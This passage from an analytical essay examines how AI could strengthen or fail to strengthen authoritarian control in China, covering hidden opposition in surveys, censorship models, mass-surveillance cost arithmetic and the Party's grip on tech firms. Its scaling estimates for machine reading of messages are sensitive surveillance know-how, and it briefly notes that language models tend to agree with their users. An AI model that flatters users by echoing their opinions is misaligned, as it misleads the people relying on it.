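Let *s* be the share of people who truly support the ruler, and *f* the share of his opponents who hide their views. If all his supporters say so openly, a survey will show:

observed support = *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*

Suppose 90 percent of a ruler's opponents tell surveys that they support him. If true support is 60 percent, a survey shows 60 + 36 = 96 percent. If true support falls to 40 percent, it shows 40 + 54 = 94 percent. The ruler has lost a third of his supporters and his majority, but the survey result has fallen by only two points. Two surveys of 1,000 people each could differ by almost that much by chance.

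Surveying a million people would remove almost all the chance error, but the ruler still wouldn't know what share of his opponents hide their views out of fear. A small error in estimating that share can cause a large error in estimating his support. When 94 percent of respondents say they support him, true support is 40 percent if 90 percent of opponents hide their views, 50 percent if 88 percent do, and 25 percent if 92 percent do.

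Repression makes this worse because it changes *f*, the share of opponents who pretend to support the ruler. If a crackdown raises *f* from 90 to 95 percent while true support falls from 60 to 40 percent, observed support rises from 96 to 97 percent. The ruler could easily conclude that the crackdown had made him more popular.

Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tried to measure this gap in China with list experiments. Half the respondents see a few harmless statements, and the other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of the sensitive one, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. About 90 percent of respondents supported the Party when asked directly, compared with 50 to 70 percent in the list experiments. These figures imply that between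 two thirds and four fifths of opponents hid their views when asked directly. True support could be even lower, since some people may not have trusted the list either.

The share of people who hide their views also depends on the subject. Few people hide their anger about a broken street lamp, but many hide what they think of Xi Jinping. Leaders can therefore learn a lot about problems like broken street lamps from better software for reading complaints, but not much about what the public thinks of them.

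### What officials hide

During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1958 to 1962 to force rapid growth, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

The political scientist Jeremy Wallace argues that Mao's successors adopted a more modest system to survive the damage he had done. He calls it "limited, quantified vision" in his book *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, which New Books Network summarises under the same title. The centre judged local officials by a few numbers and left much else alone. *How the Chinese Communist Party controls data*, The China Project's interview with Wallace, mentions economic output, fine-particle air pollution and the score sheets that superiors used to evaluate officials.

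The drawback was that officials had strong reason to improve the numbers, honestly or dishonestly, and little reason to care about anything else. In Wallace's account, problems built up in areas the centre did not monitor, until Xi responded with anti-corruption campaigns and tighter Party control. Xi himself complained about the system. Thornton recounts in *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, a review of the book, that on a visit to Hunan in 2013 Xi warned against treating officials as heroes just because their economies grew.

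### Direct feeds to the capital

The leadership can use cameras and sensors to bypass these officials, whose hopes of promotion give them a reason to distort their reports. Weber makes the best case for this, arguing that China's leaders want to see events without waiting for reports to rise through layers of bureaucrats, and that local officials will lose their ability to play down riots and exaggerate successes.

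The official ideal is "one-screen governance", in which leaders can follow a whole territory from one display. Weber describes two regional projects to combine data across provincial borders. One covers Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, with about 109 million people, and the other covers Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, with 174 million. Together they cover about a fifth of China's population. Information from Tibet, by contrast, still passes through the bureaucracy.

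In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, similarly says that machines might reduce the principal-agent problem a government has when it relies on people to watch other people. The watchers have their own interests, and the government can't fully check on them.

This argument is convincing for physical facts. A county could not hide a burning factory from a central camera feed, and satellite pictures would make it much harder to fake harvest figures today. But rulers can still reject the information they receive. In 1959 Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, after Peng wrote to him criticising the Great Leap. Officials who remember this may hesitate to show a leader an alarming satellite picture.

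Local staff also install and maintain most of the sensors. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to make the air seem cleaner, and a court later jailed them. Even without tampering, local governments influence where cameras go, which incidents get their own category and who appears in the records.

Weber also sees a political risk. Chinese leaders have long tolerated complaints about local officials because they direct anger away from Beijing. If people come to believe that Beijing can see everything, they may ask why it doesn't help them.

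The research organisation RAND published a more sceptical assessment on 30 November 2026. In it, Rinaldi and Mei examined how China's security bodies understand intelligentization and which problems they want it to solve. They found that the new platforms are meant to give the centre a better view of what is happening below, and called this a workaround rather than a restructuring. They also warned that AI may create new weaknesses in internal security while removing old ones.

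Unlike a restructuring, a platform can leave unchanged who appoints local police chiefs, who pays for their stations and whose orders they follow. Suppose a platform shows a ministry in Beijing that unpaid builders have gathered outside a county office three times this month. County leaders still decide whether to press the employer for the wages or send the police, and they write the report afterwards. If they know that the ministry is monitoring the area outside the office, they may also make sure that the builders gather somewhere else next time.

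Weber and RAND can both be right, since central leaders may see more without getting much better at making local officials act. The most useful evidence for Weber's view would be a documented case in which central leaders learned through a direct feed what local officials had hidden, and acted on it.

### Software that audits officials

The Party is also using AI to check its officials' records. The discipline inspection bodies, which investigate corruption and disloyalty, used to depend mainly on tip-offs and spot checks. Software can compare millions of payments and contracts and pick out the odd ones.

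In an October 2026 essay translated by Cowhig, Lü Jingsheng, who strongly favours such systems, collects local examples. In Yuechi, a county in Sichuan, software flagged a nursing home that was spending 20 percent more per resident than the county average. Investigators found that the deputy director had invented claims for nursing subsidies. In Xuyong, also in Sichuan, a check of nearly ten years of records turned up 35 suspicious winning bids and led to cases against seven people. In Laixi, in Shandong, a village accountant had mixed compensation for villagers' land with money from his own business. Investigators compared his accounts with the payment records and closed the case in 40 days.

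The most informative numbers come from Jingmen, a city in Hubei, where inspectors built 43 data models. The models flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries and produced 85 leads, or about one lead for every 46 flags, and a lead is not yet a proven offence. This is still a good result if a clerk can dismiss a false alarm by looking up an invoice. Lü, who advocates such systems, lists their successes but gives no figures for corruption that the models missed, so the account can't show how often they fail.

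The software works in these cases because there are two records to compare. It can check the nursing home's claims against those of other homes, and the accountant's books against the compensation payments. When a county reports that its residents are content, there is no second record to check the report against.

Corrupt officials can also adapt. Once they learn that spending 20 percent above average triggers an alert, careful ones will stay at 10 percent above. The culprits in Lü's examples are fairly minor figures, and the Party's leaders are unlikely to use the software to audit themselves. Cowhig comments that the effect of such auditing depends on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal.

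Automated auditing is harder still when superiors judge officials by what did not happen. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials must meet targets for stability maintenance, which gives them strong reasons to head off protests and petitions and to manipulate the measurements. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex that such officials will accept many false alarms to avoid missing one real threat. Suppose a county detains 100 harmless people before a Party congress and nothing happens. It can report 100 threats averted, and the centre sees a quiet county. Camera footage cannot show whether the county would have been just as quiet without the detentions.

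The central government has tried to supervise some of the software itself. Since March 2022 major platforms have had to file details of their recommendation systems in a national registry and update them when the systems change. The Cyberspace Administration can therefore see how companies say they have set their algorithms, but it may not know how many mistakes those settings cause. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a pattern in which controls tighten until people react angrily, and Beijing then loosens them abruptly, as it did with zero-covid. With better information, the government could discover its errors before people protest.

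### Training on what people dare to write

Censorship software is less reliable because it has few examples of dissent to learn from. This shortage should matter most in a crisis, when people suddenly write things that hardly ever appear in its training data.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this idea in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. As Farrell explains, Yang used a model from a Chinese social media company to score 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, for political sensitivity. This let him approximate real censors' methods and examine how training data affected them.

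Accuracy fell as repression increased, and it fell most during political crises, when a regime needs the censors most. Adding more censored posts barely helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved accuracy significantly. Law reads the research on such outside data less favourably, stressing that the added data did not make up for the bias in the domestic data. These findings are compatible if outside data corrects only part of that bias.

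*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes how free speech abroad helps train tools of repression, while censored and propagandistic text from China influences AI that democracies build. Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments depend on freer societies for accurate information without admitting it.

Yang's results are good evidence about censorship but less direct evidence about what rulers know. Yang measured whether AI could recognise sensitive posts, not whether it could estimate how many people opposed the government. Farrell moves rather quickly from censorship to rulers' knowledge, though the connection is plausible, since software that misses angry posts will also undercount them.

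Yang's experiment also came before the current language models, which were trained on large amounts of uncensored text from all over the world. These models probably already have much of the improvement that Yang got by adding Twitter data. Yang argued in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not solve the problem. That now looks too pessimistic about recognising dangerous posts, but it is still reasonable about estimating how many people silently agree with them, because those people have written nothing for a model to analyse.

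Another problem with Chinese models is that their makers censor the answers. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) summarises a study by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, who put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models more than 100 times. DeepSeek gave inaccurate answers 22 percent of the time, while no American model exceeded 10 percent. The censorship persisted when the researchers asked in English.

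Stopping a model from refusing questions is not enough to remove the Party's "information guidance", its policy of steering opinion by choosing what people hear. In *Guided Intelligence*, Alex Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including new models that developers had built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of this guidance. Versions of DeepSeek altered to stop refusing questions still gave guided answers.

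An official who asks such a model to summarise 5,000 complaints might get a summary that includes the potholes and omits the accusations against the local Party secretary. Roberts found that DeepSeek refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents and made mistakes with others. But this evidence comes from tests and anecdotes about ordinary users. Security agencies can retrain an open-weight model, and some Chinese officials have used Claude instead. A better test would be to have several models summarise the same sensitive complaints and count what each one left out.

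### Errors that confirm themselves

False information does more damage when a ruler's response to it produces more of it. Suppose a police chief believes workers from one province cause most of the trouble in his city. His officers stop these workers more often and so record more offences by them. Software trained on the records then recommends even more stops. Meanwhile, residents of another district are growing angry about a chemical plant, but few officers go there, so the data show nothing unusual.

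In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace warn that AI can make dictators more dangerous by distorting their decisions through feedback loops. Such loops also occur in democracies, where police forces have used similar software, but residents, journalists and courts there can publicly challenge the results and sometimes get the software changed. An autocrat who has silenced such critics may not learn that anything is wrong. Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims", which is fair, since the essay did not test them.

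*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model of a related trap that can arise without software. Repression makes a dictator safer in the short term but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely. AI might help somewhat, since a loyal but mediocre adviser could produce a competent analysis with a good language model, but the adviser still chooses what to ask and whether to pass on the answer. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so a leader who asks one directly may get his own opinion back.

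### Could a model infer what people hide?

By mid-2026 more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications, according to Cowhig. Many people tell chatbots things they would not tell a pollster. If the party-state could analyse these conversations, it might find that *f* is much lower in them.

Even partial frankness would help a ruler a great deal. If half of opponents hid their views from a chatbot, instead of 90 percent, a fall in true support from 60 to 40 percent would appear as a fall from 80 to 70 percent. The ruler would still overestimate his popularity, but he would almost certainly notice the decline.

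This would work only while people kept talking freely. Once people hear that someone went to prison for what he told a chatbot, they will be more careful, and *f* will rise. Roberts describes censorship and surveillance as a game of cat and mouse for this reason. To get the best measurements, a government would have to read the conversations and punish nobody, which a security service would find hard to do.

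Censorship also cuts such conversations short. Pan was asking DeepSeek about tickets for a section of the Great Wall when Mao came up, and the whole chat disappeared. The company may keep a record of a deleted chat, but the user has learned to avoid the subject.

A model could instead use data on behaviour, such as whether someone has moved savings abroad, stopped attending Party meetings or downloaded software to get round the national firewall. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, as when a student wants the software to read scientific papers. Guesses about individuals would therefore have the same problem as predictions of who will organise a protest.

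Estimating opinion across a whole province is more promising than estimating one person's, because random errors about individuals partly cancel out. But errors caused by fear remain, because fear pushes nearly everyone's visible behaviour in the same direction. To correct for them, the model's makers would need examples of people whose true views they already knew, which the party-state's own surveys can't supply.

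AI-generated text makes public opinion harder to measure online. China's Ministry of State Security has warned that networks of AI accounts can now cheaply produce large volumes of varied discussion that appears human. Chinese government offices run such campaigns too, so software that measures the public mood online could be measuring the state's own propaganda. Pan thinks nobody yet knows whether AI will make it easier to sort through information or produce so much of it that sorting becomes harder.

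Nobody has published a test of whether a frontier model can infer hidden political opinion in an authoritarian country. Researchers could run one by using list experiments to estimate true support for the government in 20 or 30 provinces, then having a model predict those estimates from behaviour or consenting users' conversations. The model would have to do better than a simple prediction from income, age and education. It would also have to detect changes in support, preferably before a crisis made them obvious, because a model that could only identify which provinces were usually discontented would have been little use to the governments of Eastern Europe in 1989.

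## What control costs and which labour AI replaces

A ruler who learns that a province is restless still has to send someone to deal with it. China employs a great many people for this, so the possible savings from AI depend on how much of their work it can do.

### Money

China's official domestic security spending was 1.44 trillion yuan in 2022, about US$214 billion, or roughly 1,000 yuan per inhabitant. The total covers the police, courts, prosecutors, justice ministry and People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. It leaves out the Ministry of State Security (whose budget is secret), the Party's political-legal committees, and whatever schools and other public bodies spend on keeping order.

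China's spending on domestic security doubled between 2012 and 2022, but its share of government spending barely changed, going from 5.6 to 5.5 percent. A decade of buying cameras and face recognition therefore didn't make control noticeably cheaper. Spending might have grown faster without the technology, but this can't be determined from the official figures, which are broken down by agency and don't separate wages from equipment.

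China's Ministry of Finance (2026) budgeted 258 billion yuan for public security in 2026, 5.9 percent more than the year before. This is only the central government's own spending. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* explains that most spending in such categories is local, and the ministry publishes no national targets by category. Local governments accounted for 86 percent of domestic security spending in 2022. If their share is still the same, a rough estimate of the national total for 2026 is 1.8 trillion yuan.

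### People

The political scientist Minxin Pei compiled the best-known staffing estimates from local yearbooks and police gazettes for his book *The Sentinel State* (2024). The Diplomat's interview about the book, also titled *The Sentinel State* (2024), gives a figure of about 2 million uniformed police, which excludes the People's Armed Police and the auxiliary officers whom local bureaus hire on contract.

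Pei estimates that 60,000 to 100,000 of these police belong to the political security units, China's domestic secret police. He assumes that they make up 3 to 5 percent of the force, based on a few local records, such as 40 officers in the city of Puyang in 1993 and 24 in a district of Ürümqi in 2012. That is one agent for every 14,000 to 23,000 people, whereas East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one full-time employee for every 165. But this comparison understates surveillance in China, because ordinary police stations do most of the routine watching under the secret police's supervision.

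Pei estimates that China has as many as 15 million informants, according to *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024). *Inside China's citizen spy network* (WBUR, 2024) gives an upper limit of 16 million. Either figure is about 1 percent of the population. Most informants are volunteers, as China Leadership Monitor notes, so the security budget leaves out most of the value of their work.

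Each informant may do little work, which the number of informants does not show. Only about 3 percent of what the most common type of informant reports concerns dissidents, banned sects and the like, and the rest is about what is going on in society. A secret police unit in an average city collects only several hundred pieces of relevant intelligence a year.

Local monitoring staff are the hardest to count. The figure of 1.4 million grid managers is a planned maximum, and much of their job is reporting rubbish and traffic problems. Some grid managers may also be informants, so adding the figures for the two groups could count some people twice.

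### Informers or machines

Pei credits informers and officers more than cameras partly because people can defeat much of the technology by wearing a mask, wrapping a phone in foil or turning on the television to drown out a microphone. But they can't easily tell which colleague is reporting on them.

Local police records contain many examples of informers at work. In 1994 police in Zhuzhou, in Hunan, used informers and technical surveillance to follow a former student leader of the Tiananmen protests, then put pressure on his business so that he couldn't use it to fund politics. In 2008 informers in Miyi, a county in Sichuan, warned police that middle school teachers were using the internet to try to organise a strike.

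These are the police's own accounts of their successes, from long before language models. They show that the police relied on informers, but not that the police would still need them today. Software might now find the Miyi teachers' plans without informers, since the teachers were discussing them online. Pei himself thinks technology makes Chinese surveillance more powerful than the Stasi's. He says police in Shanghai can locate a traveller from Beijing as soon as he turns on his phone.

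Weber accepts much of Pei's account of the present system. He calls that system "disembodied" but expects AI to give it the means to act on people directly. In one of his scenarios, an officer tells an AI system to prevent a protest from happening again. AI agents identify the protesters, bar them from public transport for two days and message their friends and relatives to mark the protesters as people to avoid. Each protester then has to spend an hour a day with an AI agent that mixes interrogation with political instruction. Officials step in only when something unusual happens. Weber also imagines a self-driving car that locks a dissident inside and takes her to a police station.

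These are scenarios, although some of the steps need little new technology. In 2022, officials in Henan stopped bank customers from travelling just by changing their health codes. The best statistical evidence for Weber is that police hiring fell after departments bought face recognition. The technology replaced some labour, but much less than he expects.

Pei and Weber also differ on why the system employs so many people. Pei thinks the Party deliberately maintains rival security agencies so that no single one controls what the leaders hear. If so, some of the labour protects the Party from its own security services, and the Party might keep it even if software could do the work. Weber answers that the leaders have direct camera feeds, but somebody has to run them, and the Party would have to watch those people too.

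### Robots in 2026

Weber's boldest prediction is that robots will move from helping officers to arresting dissidents. Hangzhou is a good place to check this prediction, because its police introduced a humanoid robot in March 2025 and have since gone further with robots than most police forces. Popa (2026) reports in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that the city put 15 robots on traffic duty in May 2026.

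Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) describes a wheeled robot, 1.88 metres tall, that spots e-bike riders without helmets, warns them politely and directs traffic with its mechanical arms. It has no gun and can't arrest anyone, so a rider who ignores it has little to fear until a human officer arrives. People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes the deputy head of a traffic squadron who still had to direct cars at the evening rush hour, with a robot helping him from the other side of the crossing.

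Police in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, have developed more than 20 specialised robot dogs, according to *AI-empowered safety*. The dogs can dispose of explosives, spray disinfectant, guide crowds and carry supplies. The police also plan to have robots patrol residential areas by themselves while officers watch through augmented reality glasses.

On 1 November 2026 a newer humanoid robot joined the patrols at the Hangzhou Marathon. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the robot's manufacturer said it was suited to repetitive roadside advice, a modest claim given the company's interest in selling its robots.

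None of these robots arrests people or visits petitioners at home. So far they have taken over some of the least political police work. Weber made his prediction only in October 2025, so it may still come true.

### Reading ten billion messages

AI is much further along with desk work, where it can make one part of the job, reading, almost free. Suppose a security agency wants a language model to read 10 billion messages a day. Models process text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or a few characters. If a message averages 50 tokens, that is 500 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens for an open-weight model, this costs $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. That is less than 0.01 percent of what China spent on domestic security in 2022.

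The true cost would be higher, because the model must also process instructions and some of the surrounding conversation. An extra 500 tokens per message would raise the bill to about $200 million a year, which the Chinese government could still easily afford.

Suppose the model flags one message in 100,000, which produces 100,000 alerts a day. If each alert takes an hour to follow up, the agency needs 12,500 officers on eight-hour shifts every day, or 17,500 in total if each works five days a week. At an assumed $20,000 a year per officer, they cost $350 million, compared with $18 million for having the AI read the messages. Halving the price of AI would therefore cut the total cost by only about 2%, while halving the number of alerts would cut it by nearly half.

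The general rule is simple. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work at no cost, and the rest of the work stays the same, then:

new cost = (1 − *a*) × original cost

If officers spend 60 percent of their time on paperwork and AI does all of it for free, the agency still pays 40 percent of the original cost. Better paperwork software can't reduce this further, and the cost is higher if the AI isn't free. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program can run when they speed up only part of it.

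However, the remaining work may grow. If the software also doubles the number of cases that officers must handle in person, the cost rises from 40 to 80 percent of the original. If it increases that number to two and a half times what it was, the agency saves nothing.

### What agents could take over

Pei and Weber are in effect arguing about how large *a* can become. For desk work, it may become very large. Suppose officers spend 40 minutes of each hour of follow-up reading the sender's other messages, looking up records and writing a report. An AI agent could do most of this today. If it did all of it, the agency would need about 4,200 officers on duty instead of 12,500.

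A stronger model could also dismiss weak alerts before an officer sees them. Reading 20,000 tokens about each alert at $1 per million tokens would cost $2,000 a day. If the model dismissed nine alerts in ten, the agency would need only about 420 officers. The model would also miss some real threats, and nobody would know how many. But the example shows why an intelligence office can now replace whole teams of analysts with AI, and the religious affairs office that Anthropic discovered did so.

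AI agents could also take over some work that officers and informants do by phone or online, such as joining a chat group under a false name, cancelling a train ticket or calling someone with a warning. A call from a machine will frighten people only as long as they believe an officer might come next, so the police would still need enough officers to make the threat credible.

An AI agent can't sit in an underground church or ask a neighbour why a petitioner has stopped answering the door. It also can't arrest people, guard them or break up a crowd. Police have to do far more of this physical work in a crisis, so the share of work that AI can do is probably smallest when the state is most short of officers.

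### Chips, dust and debt

Reading text takes few chips. If one chip could read 5,000 tokens a second, about 1,200 would be enough for the 10 billion messages. Video would take many more. Suppose a model examined one picture a minute from each of China's 700 million cameras, at 250 tokens a picture. At the same assumed price and speed, this would cost about $9 billion a year and require nearly 600,000 chips. Examining one picture a second would cost more than twice what China spent on domestic security in 2022.

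Police will therefore need older and cheaper software to choose which footage a language model processes. Cheung and Lau list limited computing power among China's unsolved problems, although Chinese military researchers credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on less powerful Chinese chips.

Cameras also need maintenance. Pei told Cheung that people are wrong to think high technology saves money. Face recognition fails when the lens is dirty, and China is a dusty country. If a worker can clean 20 cameras a day, cleaning all 700 million once a year would take about 140,000 full-time workers.

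The local governments that pay most of these bills are short of money. China's Ministry of Finance reports that they owed 54.8 trillion yuan at the end of 2025 and admits that some are in financial difficulty. Many depend on income from land sales, which has kept falling. Interest is also taking more of the money, with national payments up by more than half since 2019, according to MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026), an analysis by a German research institute.

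Pei expects local governments to cut technology first. This is plausible for new cameras, since a county can put off an upgrade more easily than it can stop paying its police. But a poor county might still want a cheap language model to get more out of the cameras and officers it already has.

Lack of money can also change what the police do. In spring 2025 China's top prosecutors launched a campaign against police forces that were enforcing the law for profit in other jurisdictions. Officers who are raising money from a company in another province have less time to watch petitioners at home.

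### More people to watch

Pei estimates that China's surveillance programmes target 0.76 to 0.91 percent of the population. He thinks an increase in that share from 1 to 2 percent, perhaps after many people lost their jobs, could overwhelm the system.

Whether Pei is right depends on how closely the police watch each person. One percent of the population is about 14 million people. If an officer can make 200 short visits a month, visiting all of them monthly takes 70,000 officers. A force of 2 million could probably find another 70,000 if the list doubled. But watching someone around the clock takes at least six officers, with two on each of three shifts. If one person in 100 on the list needed this, the police would need 840,000 officers and could not double that number. Pei's warning is therefore most convincing for a crisis in which many of the people added to the list seem dangerous.

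AI can lengthen the list even without a crisis. Some of the new work comes from people who use AI. In the first half of 2026, police investigated over 170 cases of online rumours made with AI tools and dealt with more than 190 people, according to *AI-empowered safety*. This is a tiny number for a country of China's size, but cheap monitoring could create far more work. Once software can read 10 billion messages a day, someone has to decide what to do about the 100,000 most suspicious ones. A police chief could ignore most of them, but if one of the senders later organised a protest, his superiors could find the ignored alert in the log.

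## The Party's hold over technology companies

Private companies make most of the labor-saving software that the party-state's officers use. DeepSeek and Alibaba build the language models, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance run popular apps and filter what people post. The Party depends on these companies and has spent years making sure that none of them can act against it.

### What the companies have that the state lacks

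By 2020 Alipay, the financial company Ant Group's payment app, had more than a billion users. Ant could see what they bought, whom they paid and whether they repaid their loans. The central bank had no data as detailed. Ant and Tencent had reportedly resisted giving their loan data to a state-backed credit bureau.

Platforms also decide what people see. Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Party officials worried that personalised recommendation algorithms could push aside the official top stories. In a leadership struggle, a platform could help one side by deleting posts about the other side more slowly. No Chinese company is known to have tried this, but a cautious ruler would not want to depend on a platform owner's goodwill.

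Founders' wealth and their companies' technical skill add to the Party's worry. A founder with tens of billions of dollars can hire the best engineers, buy newspapers and make friends in government. The state can train engineers, but it pays them less, and no ministry has built a model as good as DeepSeek's.

### How the Party gets its way

The most routine form of control is requiring permission to operate. Major platforms have ten working days after launching a recommendation algorithm to enter it in the national registry. The rules for public chatbots are stricter, since a company has to pass a security assessment and register the model before launch. Regulators can therefore block a product by not completing its registration. By the end of March 2025 they had registered 346 generative AI services.

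Officials can use security reviews to stop a deal. Since February 2022, a platform with personal data on more than a million users has needed a cybersecurity review before listing its shares abroad. The NDRC, the state planning agency, runs a separate review of foreign investment. Both reviews use a broad definition of national security, and a company has little chance of overturning the result in court.

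The Party operates inside companies through Party committees. Its constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work, and the Company Law obliges companies to support it. In a private company, the committee usually has no formal power over business decisions, but it passes on the Party's wishes, organises political study and gives officials a contact who knows the staff. After regulators closed ByteDance's popular joke app in 2018, the company's founder publicly apologised and promised to strengthen its Party work and expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The closure prompted these promises, but a Party committee gives a company a way to act on them.

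The Chinese state also gains influence over technology companies through small shareholdings with special rights, often called "golden shares". Foreign investors in a Chinese internet company usually own shares in a holding company abroad, while a Chinese company holds the licences. The state buys about 1 percent of that Chinese company. In 2020 a company linked to the Cyberspace Administration's investment fund bought 1 percent of Weibo's main licence holder, gaining the right to appoint one of its three directors and to veto certain decisions on content and future fundraising. A similar purchase followed at ByteDance's main Chinese company in 2021, and in 2023 the fund took a stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary.

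An ordinary shareholder with 1 percent would have almost no influence. The state's share matters because it carries a veto, which costs the state very little money. Weibo already had to obey the censors, though, so the share mainly lets an official take part in decisions instead of punishing the company afterwards.

The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law also allow officials to demand data from companies. After the crackdown on Ant began, its consumer credit service started sending borrowers' records to the central bank's credit system. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, one of the campaign's aims was to curb companies' ability to collect and use data without state oversight.

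The state also rewards companies. Police contracts helped face recognition firms develop new products, and by 2026 the state had become the country's biggest technology venture investor (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). A company that hopes for a contract or an investment has a reason to cooperate before anyone threatens it.

As a last resort, officials can stop someone from leaving the country, and Party investigators can hold a suspect for months without a lawyer. Bao Fan, a banker who had arranged many of China's largest technology deals, disappeared in February 2023. His company said he was cooperating with an investigation, and he was reportedly not free until August 2025. Such cases are rare but well known among founders.

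### Ant Group, 2020 to 2023

In October 2020 Ant was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong for around US$34 billion, which would be the largest share sale in history and valued the company at more than US$300 billion. On 24 October Jack Ma, Ant's controlling shareholder and the founder of Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai to an audience that included senior financial officials. He criticised their regulation and said Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality.

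On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and Ant's top managers and published draft rules for online lenders. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months.

The campaign then spread to other companies. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (US$2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its domestic sales in 2019, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. Two days later Ant agreed to become a financial holding company supervised by the central bank, with tighter limits on how it used Alipay to sell loans. That July the Cyberspace Administration opened its investigation of the ride-hailing company DiDi, days after its New York listing.

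In January 2023, Ant's shareholders changed their voting arrangements, cutting Jack Ma's share of the votes from over 50 percent to about 6 percent and leaving no single shareholder in control. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou had meanwhile taken 10 percent of Ant's consumer lending business. So the state removed a controlling owner and gained a stake in one subsidiary, but did not take over Ant itself.

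In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan, just under US$1 billion, and said most of the outstanding problems had been corrected. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about US$79 billion, a quarter of its value in 2020.

### Why the Party did it

The regulators had good financial reasons to act. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer credit but kept only about 2 percent of its lending on its own books. Banks and investors supplied the rest, so they would bear most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying, while Ant kept its fees. The draft rules required online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of loans made jointly with banks. If that requirement had applied to all of Ant's consumer credit, the company would have had to fund about 500 billion yuan, roughly twice what it hoped to raise from its share sale.

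But the regulators had known about these loans for months. Ant had published its figures in August, and the securities regulator had approved the listing only days before Ma's speech. Financial risk can explain why they wanted new rules, but not why they waited until 48 hours before trading to stop the sale.

Concern about competition is a good explanation for the Alibaba fine, since merchants had complained for years about exclusive contracts and regulators in Europe and the United States were also pursuing large platforms. It is a much weaker explanation for why Ma gave up most of his votes in Ant.

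The data security explanation fits DiDi best, since officials feared that American regulators might obtain Chinese travel records through its New York listing. Ant planned to list only in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The central bank did tell Ant to break its "information monopoly", but the concern was that a private company had too much information, not that foreigners would get it.

Another, more personal explanation is that Xi may not have wanted potential rivals to make a fortune from the sale. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that an official inquiry had found investors with links to powerful families behind Ant's complicated ownership. One was Boyu Capital, co-founded by a grandson of Jiang Zemin, the former president. But Boyu also invested 3.5 billion yuan in DeepSeek in 2026, so having it as an investor evidently does not doom a company.

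These motives may all be real. Ant's loans gave regulators grounds to act, Ma's speech probably explains the timing, and the change in his voting rights suggests that reducing his personal power was one aim. Singer and Sheehan add that leaders thought China was strong enough to withstand the campaign. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and many officials believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI.

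### What the campaign cost

In October 2022 Alibaba's shares traded at about a fifth of their price two years earlier. The crackdown caused only part of this fall. Lockdowns, slower growth and American threats to expel Chinese companies from US exchanges also frightened investors.

The harm to new companies is harder to measure. In an often-quoted count by the Chinese data company IT Juzi, the number of start-ups founded each year fell from about 51,000 in 2018 to 1,200 in 2023. Such databases often add small companies years late, so the true fall was probably much smaller, and it began before the crackdown. The US commission nevertheless concludes that the crackdown discouraged entrepreneurship.

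China built strong AI companies despite the crackdown, including DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot AI, which both started in 2023. But DeepSeek's money came from its founder's hedge fund, so it didn't have to persuade nervous venture investors. A less wealthy founder with an equally good idea might have failed before anyone heard of the company.

State investment can replace some of the missing private money, but it changes which companies get it. A private investor can accept nine failures for one enormous success, but an official who loses public money on nine companies may face an investigation. He therefore has reason to choose safer businesses or to demand that founders repay the money if the investment goes badly.

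### What a chatbot has to pass

The Party can control language models in more detail than it could control payment apps. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to follow "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or harms national unity. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) explains that, in practice, companies have to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter what the model writes.

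The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), turns these duties into tests. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main numbers come from a February 2024 technical document, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. That document lists 31 risks, eight of which concern political content such as subversion and separatism. The others include discrimination, business secrets and privacy.

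| What the company tests | Minimum test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| The training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
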